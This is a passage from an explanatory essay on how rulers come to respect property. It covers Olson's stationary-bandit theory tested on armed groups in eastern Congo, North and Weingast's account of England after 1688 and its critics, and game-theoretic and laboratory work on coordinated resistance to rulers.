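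They found that property and contract rights were more secure where an autocrat had been in power longer. Among democracies, security rose strongly with the age of the democratic system, even though individual leaders come and go quickly. They argue that a democracy can last only if courts and other institutions can make a defeated government leave office, and that the same institutions protect owners. A new democracy may lack these institutions, and its first elected leader may find it useful to confiscate the wealth of an unpopular minority and give it to potential voters.

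Causation could also run the other way, because a ruler who leaves property alone may make fewer enemies and so last longer. Clague and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it did not account for their result. Besley and Ghatak, however, found that regimes with longer tenure tend to have less secure property rights. Countries differ in so many ways that comparing them is unlikely to settle the matter. Researchers would learn more by watching how the same armed men treat the same villages when their prospects change.

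### Armed groups in eastern Congo

The eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo has offered such an opportunity, though the people who live there have suffered greatly. The central government lost direct control of large areas in the 1990s, and militias, foreign armed groups and army units acting on their own account have competed for them since. Some of these groups are much like small states. In 2017 one of them had about 2,400 members and taxed more than 38,000 adults in 108 villages. It conducted censuses and tax audits, issued mining permits, and set its business tax to compete with the government's.

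In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) studied when such groups settle down. His surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages and reconstructed who had controlled, taxed and protected the village and its mines in each year from 1995 to 2013. The data depend on people's memories, though the surveyors checked local experts' accounts against private interviews with households.

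He then used two jumps in mineral prices that the armed groups had not caused. In 2000, Sony's announcement of the PlayStation 2 set off a rush for coltan, an ore used in its components. The price rose from $90 to $590 per kilogram and collapsed by the end of the year. Gold rose sharply after 2006, as investors looked for a safe investment. Miners can hide gold more easily than coltan. A miner digs about 20 kilograms of coltan a day, which porters carry out in sacks, while a day's gold weighs a few grams and some miners hide it by swallowing it.

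When the price of coltan rose, armed groups fought for the mines. The share of coltan areas attacked was 65 percentage points higher in 2000 than in 1999. The winners then stayed, set up customs posts on the paths out of the mines and provided security. Doubling the coltan price raised an index of taxation, control and protection at the mines by a modest 0.16 standard deviations. The effect was concentrated near airstrips, from which traders could fly the ore out.

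When the price of gold rose, the groups settled in the villages where the miners' families spent their money. Because the groups could not find the gold to tax it, they sold work permits and taxed the food markets. Doubling the gold price raised an index of control and protection in these villages by 0.33 standard deviations. Both responses fit Olson's account of a bandit who settles where regular taxation pays.

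The effects on the population support the theory less well. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by cattle purchases, weddings and migration into the village. To separate the effect of armed groups from their choice of richer villages, he compared places that groups left after a 2003 peace agreement with places that had no such group. Having a militia in the village raised the welfare index by 0.71 standard deviations, but having the main foreign-backed group there had no clear effect, even though foreign-backed groups also collected taxes and provided security at mines. A settled bandit who provides protection may therefore leave people no better off, as Moselle and Polak warned.

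Sánchez de la Sierra's explanation is that militias cared more about the population, but his own figures raise some doubt about this. The favorable result comes mainly from regional militias, which operated far from home and had weak local ties. Households considered them legitimate in only 20 percent of cases, barely more than the 17 percent for foreign-backed groups, so something other than popularity may explain the result.

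The price shocks changed how much there was to tax, but not how long a group could expect to stay, which is the other half of Olson's argument. *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) tested that half with the same villages by following the FDLR, a group founded by former Rwandan soldiers and militiamen who had taken part in the 1994 genocide. The group had a reputation for extreme brutality and few ties to the Congolese population. Yet by 2009 it governed the chiefdom of Basile, an area about the size of Rhode Island, and rarely attacked the villages there. It ran courts in 94 percent of them and collected about $500 per village each year through a poll tax, six times what it made from pillage.

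In March 2009, 22,000 Congolese and 8,000 United Nations soldiers began an operation to drive out the FDLR, which retreated into a nearby forest. With the army present, the group could no longer tax villages regularly, but the army was too thinly spread to stop short raids at night. The share of villages in which the group collected taxes fell from 96 percent to 17 percent. Before the operation, it had pillaged 9 percent of these villages in an average year. Afterwards the figure rose by 23 percentage points relative to villages elsewhere, as the same men robbed people they had previously protected.

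This is the best direct evidence for Olson's claim about time horizons, though it comes from only 18 villages under the group's rule. Henn and colleagues found no sign that the raids were mainly punishment for helping the army or attempts to retake territory. It is harder to rule out that the fighters simply needed food. The operation took away the group's current income as well as the income it expected later, and armed men hiding in a forest without food may raid villages whatever they expect to happen next year. Interviews with former fighters, however, support the time-horizon explanation. One said that fighters who know they will soon lose a village steal as much as possible first.

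*Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, the published version of the study by Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, also describes what happened when the government negotiated with rebels instead of attacking them. The surge in plunder did not occur, but the deals damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form. A government that leaves a stationary bandit in place spares his subjects this plunder, but it also shows other armed men that his position is worth having.

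### When output does not depend on restraint

Olson's argument depends on the assumption that output falls when the ruler takes more. In the tax example, suppose output is 100(1−*t*)<sup>*a*</sup>, where *a* measures how strongly people's production responds to what they keep. The tax rate *t* that brings in the most revenue is then 1/(1+*a*). This is 50 percent when *a* is 1, as in the original example, and 80 percent when *a* is 0.25. If *a* is zero, output is the same whatever the ruler leaves, so he takes all of it.

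A long reign protects property only if seizing it would reduce future output. A patient ruler holds back because he cares about that output, so if seizure would not reduce it, he has as much reason to seize as a desperate ruler. Even very productive property can be unprotected for this reason. A ruler who can keep an oil well running with a few hired engineers loses little by taking the income from everyone else.

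The Congolese miners had some protection because the bandits needed them to keep coming to work, and the gold miners had a little more because they could hide what they found. One former fighter told Henn and colleagues that "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it." This protects his subjects only if what he gets depends on leaving them something. A farmer who loses the harvest stops planting, but a landlord who only collects rent can't respond that way, since the field yields the same crop whoever receives the rent. The ruler can take that rent without losing anything himself, unless doing so frightens people whose work or investment he still needs.

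## Parliament's limits on the English crown after 1688

An autocrat can break a promise to respect property whenever he chooses. North and Weingast argued that England found a more durable arrangement in 1688–89, when Parliament removed several decisions from the king's control.

In November 1688 William of Orange, the military commander of the Dutch Republic, landed in England with an army. English politicians had invited him to oppose his father-in-law, King James II, who fled to France. Parliament offered the crown to William and his wife Mary, and they accepted new limits on royal power. Historians call these events the Glorious Revolution.

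In North and Weingast's account, kings who were short of money had taken property because nobody could stop them. After 1688 a king could no longer raise taxes, change the terms of a loan or dismiss a judge by himself. Parliament represented people with wealth, who could now refuse to let him take it. Lenders therefore trusted the government, which borrowed on a scale that no Stuart king had managed. North and Weingast inferred from this that private property in general had become safer. Economic historians have attacked this inference more heavily than the rest of the argument.

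### How the Stuarts raised money

When the Stuarts came to the English throne in 1603, people still expected a king to "live on his own", which meant paying for the government from his lands and customary revenues and asking Parliament for taxes only in exceptional cases such as war. These revenues no longer covered the cost. Elizabeth I had already sold a quarter of the crown's lands, James I sold another quarter, and Charles I sold the rest. Each sale helped cover that year's deficit but made later deficits larger, because the crown lost the income from the land.

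The crown also borrowed from people who did not dare to refuse. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. When the year was up, he paid the interest but demanded a renewal instead of repaying the principal. He then paid no interest for several years. The crown cut the rate to 8 percent in 1624 and did not repay the lenders until 1628. It had also borrowed £116,381 in 1611–12, and more than four years later it still owed £112,000. In 1626 the crown imprisoned leading men who refused to lend, or held them ready for military service abroad. Such loans came to resemble taxes, but the king could demand them without Parliament's consent.

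Selling monopolies probably did more harm to investment. Patents had originally protected new inventions, but the crown began to sell exclusive rights over established trades such as soap and starch. The best targets were profitable businesses whose owners had no influence with the king. A soap maker who lost the right to make soap lost both his future profits and the money he had sunk in his works, so North and Weingast compared the effect to a tax of more than 100 percent on profits. Buyers of royal favors were not safe either. James I offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. Once the first buyers had paid, he had nothing to gain from keeping the title rare, so he sold more than he had promised, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

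The law already forbade some of this. The common-law courts ruled against monopolies, and in 1624 Parliament banned the sale of monopolies over existing businesses. But the ban meant little because the king, who sold the monopolies, had the final say over the courts. He paid the judges and could dismiss them, and the crown removed Chief Justices Coke and Crew for ruling against it. He could also issue proclamations and enforce them through his own courts, the most powerful of which was the Star Chamber.

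Conflict over money, religion and royal power led to civil war in the 1640s. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, and Charles I was executed in 1649. The Stuarts returned in 1660 and were defaulting again within twelve years. By 1671 Charles II had committed all his income to regular expenses and interest, and Parliament would give him no more. Quinn's *The Glorious Revolution of 1688* describes how Charles then made a secret treaty with Louis XIV of France, who paid him to join a war against the Dutch. To free more cash for the war, Charles stopped payment in 1672 on more than a million pounds of debt and arranged for a few bankers to take the loss. This default became known as the Stop of the Exchequer. The war went badly, but Charles made peace with Parliament and kept his throne.

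Quinn points out that that outcome damaged the next king's credibility. Suppose a king values gaining absolute power at 100 and losing the throne at minus 300. On average, he gains by trying for absolute power only if his chance of success is above 75 percent. If failure just returns him to where he started, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. James II had seen his brother fail without losing much, so his own promises to respect Parliament had little credibility when he became king in 1685.

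### What the settlement changed

After 1688 the crown lost its main ways of raising money without Parliament. During the 1690s Parliament stopped granting taxes for the monarch's lifetime and began to renew them regularly. It also specified how the crown could spend new revenue and audited the accounts. A king who misused one year's money could expect difficulty getting the next year's. Even an impatient king had to take that threat seriously, because he would lose the money within months.

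For each new long-term loan, Parliament passed a law that set aside a particular tax to pay the interest, so payment no longer depended on the king's decision each year. When some of these taxes raised too little, Parliament created a fund in 1698 to make up the difference. A king who wanted to default now needed the agreement of the House of Commons and the House of Lords. If the king, the Commons and the Lords each favored default in half of all emergencies, independently of one another, all three would agree in only one emergency in eight.

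Judges also gained protection. They now kept their posts during good behavior, a rule the Act of Settlement wrote into law in 1701. The king could remove a judge only after a criminal conviction or with the support of both houses. A merchant with a claim against the crown could therefore take it to a judge the crown could not dismiss for ruling against it.

The Bank of England gave the government another reason not to default. In 1694 the government needed a large loan and invited the lenders to form a company with the right to operate as a bank. The Bank handled the government's loan accounts, and it could not lend to the crown without Parliament's consent. The historian Thomas Macaulay observed that the Bank would have had to stop its own payments at once if the government had stopped paying it interest. A default would thus have wrecked the institution that the government relied on for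 its next loan. Scattered lenders have trouble punishing a king, because he can cheat some of them and borrow from the others. Cheating only some lenders became harder as a few companies took over most of the lending. Quinn (2008), in *Securitization of Sovereign Debt*, calculates that the Bank of England, the South Sea Company and the East India Company held 80 percent of the national debt by 1720.

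A king who ignored all these rules also risked his throne. Parliament had now removed two of the four Stuart kings, the second much more easily than the first. North and Weingast thought the crown would probably have won its earlier struggle with Parliament if it had had a standing army, as the French and Spanish kings did. James II did have a large army, which according to Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, grew from about 9,000 men under Charles II to more than 30,000 by November 1688. Many of them deserted to William before any battle, so an army did not guarantee the safety of a king who had alienated its officers.

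Deposing a king was too drastic for Parliament to threaten over every unauthorized payment. The political scientist Gary Cox, in *War, Moral Hazard and Ministerial Responsibility* (2011), emphasized instead that Parliament increasingly held ministers responsible for what the crown did. Impeaching a minister or forcing him out of office was far easier than a revolution, so a minister who received an improper order had a personal reason to refuse it. The king could still want to break a promise, but he needed ministers to carry out the decision.

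William accepted these limits because he needed money for a war against France. Parliament gave him far more than earlier kings had managed to take. This made the bargain close to self-enforcing on the king's side, since he would have lost his best source of funds by breaking it.

Parliament could have used its new powers to take property itself. North and Weingast gave several reasons why it held back. Only the crown could propose spending and only Parliament could authorize it, so a group that wanted a favor at public expense had to win over both. Parliament had destroyed the administration through which Charles I enforced his economic orders, and many groups would have opposed rebuilding it. The Whigs, who dominated much of the period, drew support from merchants and financiers who did not want the state interfering in their business. These reasons depended on who held power, and North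 and Weingast acknowledged that the checks on Parliament weakened as the crown declined in the later eighteenth century.

### Debt and interest rates

Borrowing terms are a useful measure of trust because a lender to a government usually has nothing to rely on but its promise. Suppose a safe loan pays 4 percent, which is what Holland paid on long-term loans before the Revolution. If lenders see a probability *p* each year that the borrower will repay nothing, they need an interest rate *i* such that

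(1−*p*)(1+*i*) = 1.04.

Before 1688 the English crown could borrow only small sums for short periods, at rates between 6 and 30 percent. If lenders could earn 4 percent safely elsewhere and would lose everything in a default, a rate of 14 percent corresponds to a yearly default risk of about 9 percent, and a rate of 30 percent to a risk of 20 percent. The amount borrowed is also evidence of lenders' trust, since they may refuse to lend a large sum at any rate to a borrower they distrust.

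North and Weingast collected the following figures, in millions of pounds.

| Year | Government spending | Government debt |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.8 | about 1 |
| 1697 | 7.9 | 16.7 |
| 1710 | 9.8 | 21.4 |
| 1720 | 6.0 | 54.0 |
| 1750 | 7.2 | 78.0 |

In nine years of war, the government's debt rose from 2 or 3 percent of national income to about 40 percent. By 1720 it roughly equaled national income. Meanwhile, the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent at the end of the decade, and to 3 percent in the 1730s. The government also did not cheat its lenders through inflation. Prices rose by a little over 20 percent between 1690 and 1710 and then fell back.

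The fall in interest rates is smaller than it looks. In March 1694 the government borrowed £1 million at 14 percent and £1.2 million at 8 percent. Trust in the government could hardly have changed that much within a month, so the gap must come from the terms. The 14 percent loan was a lottery loan whose payments ended after 16 years, so part of each payment repaid the principal, and the actual return was about 11.5 percent. The 8 percent loan founded the Bank of England, and its lenders accepted a lower rate partly because they also received a valuable charter. The growth of the debt is therefore stronger evidence than the first few interest rates.

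### Did lenders trust the new government?

*Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) covers a century of British borrowing and finds that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution. British rates moved together with Dutch ones, which suggests that much of the later fall in British rates came from conditions both countries shared. Britain had less debt per person than Holland until about 1780, and it did not borrow at lower rates than European states that protected property less. Sussman and Yafeh concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run. Their later study, *Institutions, Deficits, and Wars*, reports the same pattern in other places and periods, where wars and instability reliably affected borrowing costs and reforms usually did not.

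This is a serious objection to the claim that the settlement won lenders' trust at once. But much of the risk in the 1690s came from outside the settlement. James II was living in France under Louis XIV's protection, and if he had regained the throne he would have had little reason to repay money that William had borrowed to fight him. A lender who believed Parliament would always pay could still demand a high rate in case that happened. The government was also borrowing far more than before, which tends to raise interest rates even when trust is unchanged.

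Comparing the interest rates paid by the government and private borrowers can separate lenders' trust in the government from the general price of credit. Quinn reports that the government paid 4 percentage points more than private borrowers during the war of 1688–97. In 1698–1705, after the peace had left William on the throne, it paid slightly less than they did. This timing fits the idea that lenders had worried more about whether the new regime would survive than about whether it would keep its promises.

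In *The Stop of the Exchequer and the Secondary Market* (2019), Li followed a single debt across the Revolution. Investors who held the debts that Charles II had frozen in 1672 could sell their claims, and the prices show what return buyers demanded. Although the interest had gone unpaid for years, when Parliament authorized payments to resume, buyers demanded a lower return than they had while Charles II was paying. That return soon came close to the return on other investments. Because the debt was the same, this comparison avoids the problem of the lottery loan and the Bank's charter, and it is some of the best evidence for North and Weingast's argument.

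Lenders' trust also depended on which party controlled Parliament. A group that pays a share *t* of all taxes and holds a share *b* of the debt gains (*t*−*b*) times the debt if the government defaults. If landowners paid 40 percent of taxes and held 10 percent of a £50 million debt, they would gain £15 million from a default. Such landowners might defend their own estates and still vote to default. Three separate vetoes would not protect the government's creditors if these landowners controlled all of them.

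The political scientist David Stasavage argued in *Credible Commitments in Early Modern Europe* (2002) that creditors were safe because the Whig party allied them with other groups. Financiers supported religious freedom for Protestants outside the Church of England, and these Protestants helped protect the financiers' loans. Creditors could therefore block a default without being a majority. The rival Tories relied more on country gentlemen, who resented paying taxes for the benefit of London financiers. Stasavage later found that borrowing costs did not fall permanently until after the Whigs gained firm control of Parliament in 1715, which would help explain the long delay that Sussman and Yafeh observed.

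The Tories had a chance to default on the government's debt after they won the election of 1710. Nervous investors sold Bank of England stock, but the new government kept paying. It still had a war to finance, so it may have paid as much because it needed new loans as because of any constitutional rule.

Investors have sometimes responded to reform more quickly than they did in England. Several American states defaulted on their debts in the 1840s, and some of them then wrote limits on borrowing into their constitutions. Beach found that the bonds of defaulting states rose by 4 to 12 percent after such reforms. Investors may have been readier to believe these states because there was no exiled king who might return and cancel their debts.

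### Did other property become safer?

In *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996), Gregory Clark looked for signs of insecure property rights in the English land market. A buyer who might lose a field will pay less for it. If a field earns a rent of 5 a year and buyers want a return of 5 percent, a safe field sells for 100. With a 2 percent chance each year of losing it, the price falls to about 71, so the same rent is 7 percent of the price. A political crisis that threatened landowners should therefore cause a jump in the rate of return on land.

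Clark found no such jump. According to Koyama's summary, neither the Civil War nor the Glorious Revolution affected returns on farmland or the price of land, although wars did affect rents in the Dutch province of Zeeland. English landowners seem to have felt secure long before 1688, so the settlement can't have made ordinary farmland much safer. Clark's evidence is less relevant to the loans, trading rights and cash that the Stuarts had taken.

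Some landowners did have reason to worry. Koyama describes how families who owned land that Henry VIII had taken from the monasteries feared that a Catholic king might return it to the Church. James II commissioned a book to reassure them, which suggests the worry was common. He also expelled the fellows of Magdalen College, Oxford, whose positions many people regarded as property. These fears concerned specific kinds of property and arose more from religion than from royal debts.

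Private interest rates offer little support for the broader claim either. The loan books of the Corporation of London, the city's governing body, show that its borrowing rates fell along with Amsterdam's before the Revolution, to about 4 percent by 1680. Quinn (2001), in *The Glorious Revolution's Effect on English Private Finance*, studied a London banker's loans between 1680 and 1705 and found that private rates rose after 1688. During the war, the government apparently crowded out private borrowers, because lenders who could now trust it had less reason to lend to anyone else. Rates can also rise because secure owners want to borrow for more projects. Historians would need a reliable figure for total business investment to tell these explanations apart, and nobody has constructed one.

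North and Weingast's evidence came partly from the growth of finance itself. Trade in short-dated securities rose from about £300,000 a year in the early 1690s to £11 million by the early 1710s, and London had about 25 banks by the 1720s. Peter Temin and Hans-Joachim Voth studied one of these banks, Hoare's, in *Private Borrowing during the Financial Revolution*. They confirmed that its loans were cheap but found that few people could get them. In 1714 the government lowered the maximum legal interest rate, which sharply reduced the number of clients the bank could serve at a profit.

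Investment in roads and rivers provides better evidence. A promoter who deepens a river can recover his money only through his legal right to charge tolls, so he is as exposed as any owner in the harvest game. Earlier in the seventeenth century, both the crown and Parliament granted such rights, and a promoter could lose his when power changed hands. In *Did the Glorious Revolution Contribute to the Transport Revolution?* (2011), Dan Bogart found that these rights became more secure after 1689 and that investment in roads and rivers rose substantially from the mid-1690s. The timing supports North and Weingast's theory, under which insecure rights discourage this kind of investment.

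The same projects show that Parliament made property safe only up to a point. A new road or canal crosses many people's land, and any owner with an absolute right to refuse could block it. Works in Progress' *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* argues that fragmented ownership made improvements unprofitable across much of Europe. In Britain, Parliament could override such owners, and Julian Hoppit's *Compulsion, Compensation and Property Rights in Britain, 1688–1833* (2011) shows how willing it was to do so. Parliament forced owners to sell land for transport and defense, and in 1747 it abolished the hereditary courts that Scottish lords had owned as property.

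Parliament usually paid owners when it forced them to sell, and a forced sale for full compensation is not expropriation. But Parliament also decided how much to pay, and no court could overrule it. The settlement limited what a king could do alone but placed no comparable limit on what he could do with the agreement of the Lords and Commons.

### Whose property Parliament protected

Parliament's treatment of owners depended heavily on whether it represented them. When it abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it voted £20 million in compensation to slaveholders, who had friends and relatives in both houses. Enslaved people had no vote and received nothing for their stolen labor.

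Catholics in Ireland had little protection either. After William defeated James's supporters there, his government confiscated many of their estates, and Catholics' share of Irish land fell from about 22 percent in 1688 to 14 percent in 1703. Landowners in England and creditors in London had secure property under the same crown, which shows that a constitution can protect some people's wealth very well while leaving other people's exposed.

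Taxpayers who could not vote also paid much of what the government owed its creditors. The government backed many new loans with excises and customs duties, which raised the price of everyday goods for people who had no say in Parliament. *What We Can Learn from the Early History of Sovereign Debt* (Stasavage 2015) uses evidence from seven centuries of European history to argue more broadly that states borrowed most easily where creditors had privileged access to decisions and the taxpayers who repaid them had little influence. A low interest rate is therefore evidence that lenders felt safe, but not that other people did.

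### A crown that needed money

North and Weingast's explanation of public debt has held up better than their claim about property in general. Parliament's control over money probably did make the government a more trustworthy borrower, though lenders took time to believe it. In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), Cox defended the Revolution as a turning point, but he relied on different reforms from those North and Weingast emphasized. Koyama doubts that securing property was the main achievement. He argues that the settlement lasted because it rested on a coalition of elites who broadly agreed about religion, foreign policy and royal power. Of the 66 Tories who had sat in James II's Parliament of 1685, 22 actively supported the Revolution and 18 opposed it, so James fell partly because he lost people who had once defended him.

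On either account, Parliament had power over the king because he needed money from people it represented. Earlier kings had escaped that power whenever they found another source of money. In the 1630s Charles I raised so much from new customs duties that he nearly balanced his budget without calling Parliament. Charles II took French money and did not summon Parliament in his last years. James II tried to fill Parliament with loyalists, who might have voted him enough permanent revenue to rule without it.

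William could not escape Parliament this way, because his war cost more than he could raise without it. War normally makes a ruler more dangerous to property owners, but this one also forced William to ask Parliament for money every year. A parliament with the legal right to refuse taxes has much less power over a ruler who can pay his soldiers from other income.

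## How subjects acting together can hold a ruler to limits

Parliament could refuse William money because enough of his subjects would have backed it if he had tried to collect taxes without its consent. A written limit on a ruler does not settle who will enforce it. Weingast argued in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) that citizens have to enforce the limit themselves. They need to act together to do so, but a ruler can pay some of them not to take part.

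### Buying off half the country

In Weingast's game, a ruler faces two groups, A and B, and needs the support of at least one to stay in power. He can leave both alone, take from both, or take from one and share the proceeds with the other. The groups then decide at the same time whether to resist. If both resist, the attempt fails and the ruler loses power. If only one resists, he keeps what he took.

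Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, assign payoffs to this game for a laboratory experiment. A group loses 6 when the ruler takes from it, but half of that is wasted, so he gains 3. If he takes only from A, he gives 1 to B and keeps 2. A group that resists loses 1 whether or not the resistance works. The table compares each outcome with the one in which the ruler takes nothing.

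| Response when the ruler takes from A | A | B | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group resists | −6 | +1 | +2 |
| Only A resists | −7 | +1 | +2 |
| Only B resists | −6 | 0 | +2 |
| Both resist | −1 | −1 | Loses power |

B does better by staying quiet whatever A does. A knows this and does not waste effort on a protest that will fail. The ruler goes unpunished, although the three of them together end up 3 poorer.

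If the game repeats every year, the groups can protect each other. Suppose each group resists any taking, whoever the victim is, as long as the other has always done the same. If either group ever stands by, they stop helping each other and the ruler takes from both from then on. B now has to compare a gain of 1 this year and a loss of 6 in every later year with a single loss of 1 from resisting. Resisting is better if

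6*d*/(1−*d*) ≥ 2,

and so if B's discount factor *d* is at least 0.25. Even if the ruler gave B all 3 units of his gain, the threshold would rise only to 0.4. The groups can therefore be far less patient than the ruler in the harvest game, who needed a discount factor of 0.9. A ruler who expects both to resist takes nothing, so neither group ever has to fight.

But the repeated game has another stable outcome, in which the ruler takes from A and B accepts its share every year. B has no selfish reason to defend A unless it expects A to return the favor and expects the ruler to turn on B otherwise. The payoffs guarantee neither expectation. Weingast therefore described policing rights as a coordination problem, made harder by the groups' different positions.

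### Why the line has to be public

Coordination is a problem even when the ruler takes from both groups. A group that gives in loses 6. A group that resists loses 1 if the other joins in and 7 if it doesn't, so it should resist only if it sees at least a one-in-six chance that the other will too. If the ruler adds 2 to both losses from resisting, for instance by jailing protesters, the required chance rises to one in two. Each group therefore has to judge whether the other has noticed the taking and considers it a violation. A ruler can exploit this by acting in secret or taking in ways that are hard to recognize as violations.

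The groups may also disagree about what counts as a violation. Suppose landowners would resist any tax above 10 percent, while merchants would tolerate up to 20. A ruler who charges 18 percent meets resistance only from the landowners. If a charter sets the limit at 15, the same tax breaks a rule that both groups know, and each can expect the other to react, even if neither thinks 15 is the ideal limit. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a solution a focal point, one that people choose because they expect each other to choose it.

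Officials who carry out a ruler's orders face a similar problem. An officer who alone refuses to seize a farm loses his job, but the order fails if all the officers refuse. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that human rights laws can coordinate these officials if the laws are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does. On this view, publicizing a law can make a government more likely to obey it, even if nothing else about its enforcement changes. A court without soldiers can help in the same way, because everyone learns from its ruling at the same time that the government has exceeded its limits.

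In the United States, members of a favored group helped defend a limit on those in power. In the late 1790s, the governing Federalists prosecuted newspapermen who criticized them. Weingast, quoted by Econlib, writes that enough Federalist voters agreed with the opposition leader, Thomas Jefferson, that their own side was abusing its powers, and that they helped vote out President John Adams in 1800.

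Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, observed that constitutions often come out of crises, with 1688 as one of his main examples. The game suggests this is because a ruler who threatens both groups at once, as James II did when he alienated the Tories, gives them a shared interest in resisting and an occasion to agree on what the limits should be.

### Merchants who could leave together

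Foreign merchants who distrusted the ruler of a medieval trading city could take their business elsewhere. In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argued that merchant guilds emerged because they let rulers credibly promise these merchants security.

An invented example shows why one merchant's threat to leave is not enough. Suppose the first merchant to trade in a city brings its ruler 19 a year, the second 17, and so on down to 1 for the tenth, because each new arrival adds less to a market that others already supply. The ruler can gain 30 by seizing any merchant's goods. His discount factor is 0.8, so losing 1 a year from next year onward costs him 4 today. If only the victim stays away, robbing the tenth merchant costs the ruler 4 and robbing the seventh costs him 28. Both losses are smaller than the 30 he gains, so only six merchants can trade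 safely.

If all ten merchants leave whenever the ruler robs one of them, he loses 400, which is more than the 300 he would gain by robbing them all at once. The threat makes the merchants safe and raises the ruler's income from 84 to 100 a year, so he has a reason to welcome an organization that can punish him.

A merchant who returns while the others maintain an embargo is worth 19 a year to the ruler, who would lose 76 by robbing him. The ruler can therefore credibly offer him safety and good terms, which tempts merchants to break the embargo. Greif and colleagues concluded that guilds needed a way to make their members obey an embargo. In *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (2011), von der Fehr and Harbord argue instead that guilds had to be able to restrict their membership but did not need to enforce embargoes internally. Cartels restrict membership too, so a closed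 guild may have existed to protect its members' goods, to raise their prices, or both.

### A court that can depose the king

An autocrat also has trouble making credible promises to the people who put him in power. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) considers a leader who needs captains to fight for him but can reward them only after he wins. Once he has won, he does not need them until the next challenger appears, so he is tempted not to reward them.

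In Myerson's numerical example, the ruler collects 90 a year and faces a challenger every five years on average. Fighting costs each captain 5. If each side has 30 captains, the ruler has an even chance of winning, and a captain will fight only if he expects pay of at least 2.5 a year for as long as the ruler stays in power. Paying the 30 captains costs 75 a year, which leaves the ruler 15.

A leader who keeps paying his captains values his position at 100. If he stops paying them, his position is worth 360 to him, because he keeps the whole 90 until the next challenger finds him without an army. The captains can work this out, so none of them will fight for him.

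The leader can solve this problem by gathering his captains in a court, where each learns how he treats the others and where together they can depose him. If they would depose him at once for cheating any one of them, cheating would leave him with nothing instead of 360, so his promise becomes believable. A court that can only refuse to fight next time does not help in this example, because he can still enjoy the 360 in the meantime. Myerson calculates that a leader whose captains never share information cannot credibly raise any force against a rival with more than about 12 captains. The limit is about 16 with a court that can only refuse to fight and 38 with one that can depose him. An ambitious leader therefore gains by giving his supporters the power to remove him.

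Myerson's social contract is between a ruler and his active supporters, the captains, and excludes the general population. The captains may live off what the ruler takes from everyone else. A ruler whose weapons worked without captains would not need even this contract.

### Testing the game on students

Coordinated resistance is hard to test with historical evidence because a ruler who expects it may never provoke it. Cason and Mui tested it by paying students to play Weingast's game, described in neutral language, with one student as the leader and two as responders.

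In *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (2007), Cason and Mui studied one-shot play. Without communication, the leader took nothing 7 percent of the time. When the responders could exchange nonbinding messages, this rose to between 25 and 37 percent, depending on whether they communicated before or after the leader's decision. If people were purely self-interested, the messages would change nothing, because the favored responder earns more by not resisting, whatever she has promised. Some people evidently give up earnings to stop a leader from taking from someone else. Leaders who could see the messages used them to choose whom to take from.

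The 2012 study added repeated play, with 378 students in 42 sessions. In one version, each game had a one-in-eight chance of ending after every round, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.875, well above the 0.25 that mutual defense requires. Yet without communication, leaders took from one responder and paid off the other at least half the time. When leaders took from both responders in the first ten rounds, both resisted 69 percent of the time. Leaders learned from this, and afterwards 95.5 percent of takings had a single victim.

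Leaders also punished favored responders who resisted, a possibility that Weingast's analysis had left out. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round games in which the leader took from responders in at least six rounds. In nine of these games, only the favored responder had resisted in the first round, and the leader made that responder the next victim in eight of the nine. Favored responders resisted significantly more often when the experimenters hid from the leader which responder was which, a protection like the one a secret ballot gives voters.

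Resisting early was often worthwhile. The leader tried to divide the responders but later gave up in 30 of the eight-round games, and a favored responder had resisted in 26 of those. Private messages substantially reduced divide-and-conquer even in repeated games, mainly when the favored responder said she would resist. Cason and Mui later replaced each player with a group and found the same rates of resistance and divide-and-conquer.

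These experiments probably overstate how readily people resist. Students risk a few dollars in them, while real resisters may risk prison or death, and two responders can coordinate far more easily than millions of citizens. The evidence that communication helps is more convincing, because behavior changed when players could communicate even though the payoffs stayed the same.

### Can everyone just renegotiate?

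In *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, Muthoo and Shepsle (2017) point out that people break, reinterpret and revise rules. They ask whether this makes rules too unstable a foundation for the study of institutions. In Weingast's game, the rule is that the groups stop helping each other forever once one accepts a bribe. But both would then lose 6 every year, so both would rather forgive and start again. If B expects immediate forgiveness, it has no reason to refuse the bribe.

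The punishment can be short, because B loses much more in a year without protection than it gains from the bribe. If the groups stop helping each other for just one year, B compares a gain of 1 followed by a loss of 6 with a single loss of 1, and it resists if its discount factor is at least one third. In the harvest game, by contrast, owners had to stop planting for more than nine years to deter even the most patient ruler.

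A ruler who sees both groups preparing to resist can also renegotiate by offering to give back what he took, and they may accept to avoid a fight. But if they always accept, he risks nothing by trying again. Charles II kept his throne after making peace with Parliament, so his brother, James II, had less to fear.

A broader criticism is that power explains more than rules do. Moe argues in *Power and Political Institutions* that theories of this kind often discuss power but still treat institutions mainly as a product of voluntary cooperation. A constitution may only record who could hurt whom when it was written, and lose its force when that changes. Those meant to enforce it may also give in to bribes or threats, a problem Bandeira (2024) studies in a model of constitutions and powerful leaders.

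The best reply is that the same distribution of power can support both outcomes in Weingast's game. Power determines whether joint resistance could succeed, but not whether each group expects the other to join in. The laboratory messages changed those expectations without giving anyone more power. A public rule can do the same if subjects have enough power for joint resistance to succeed.

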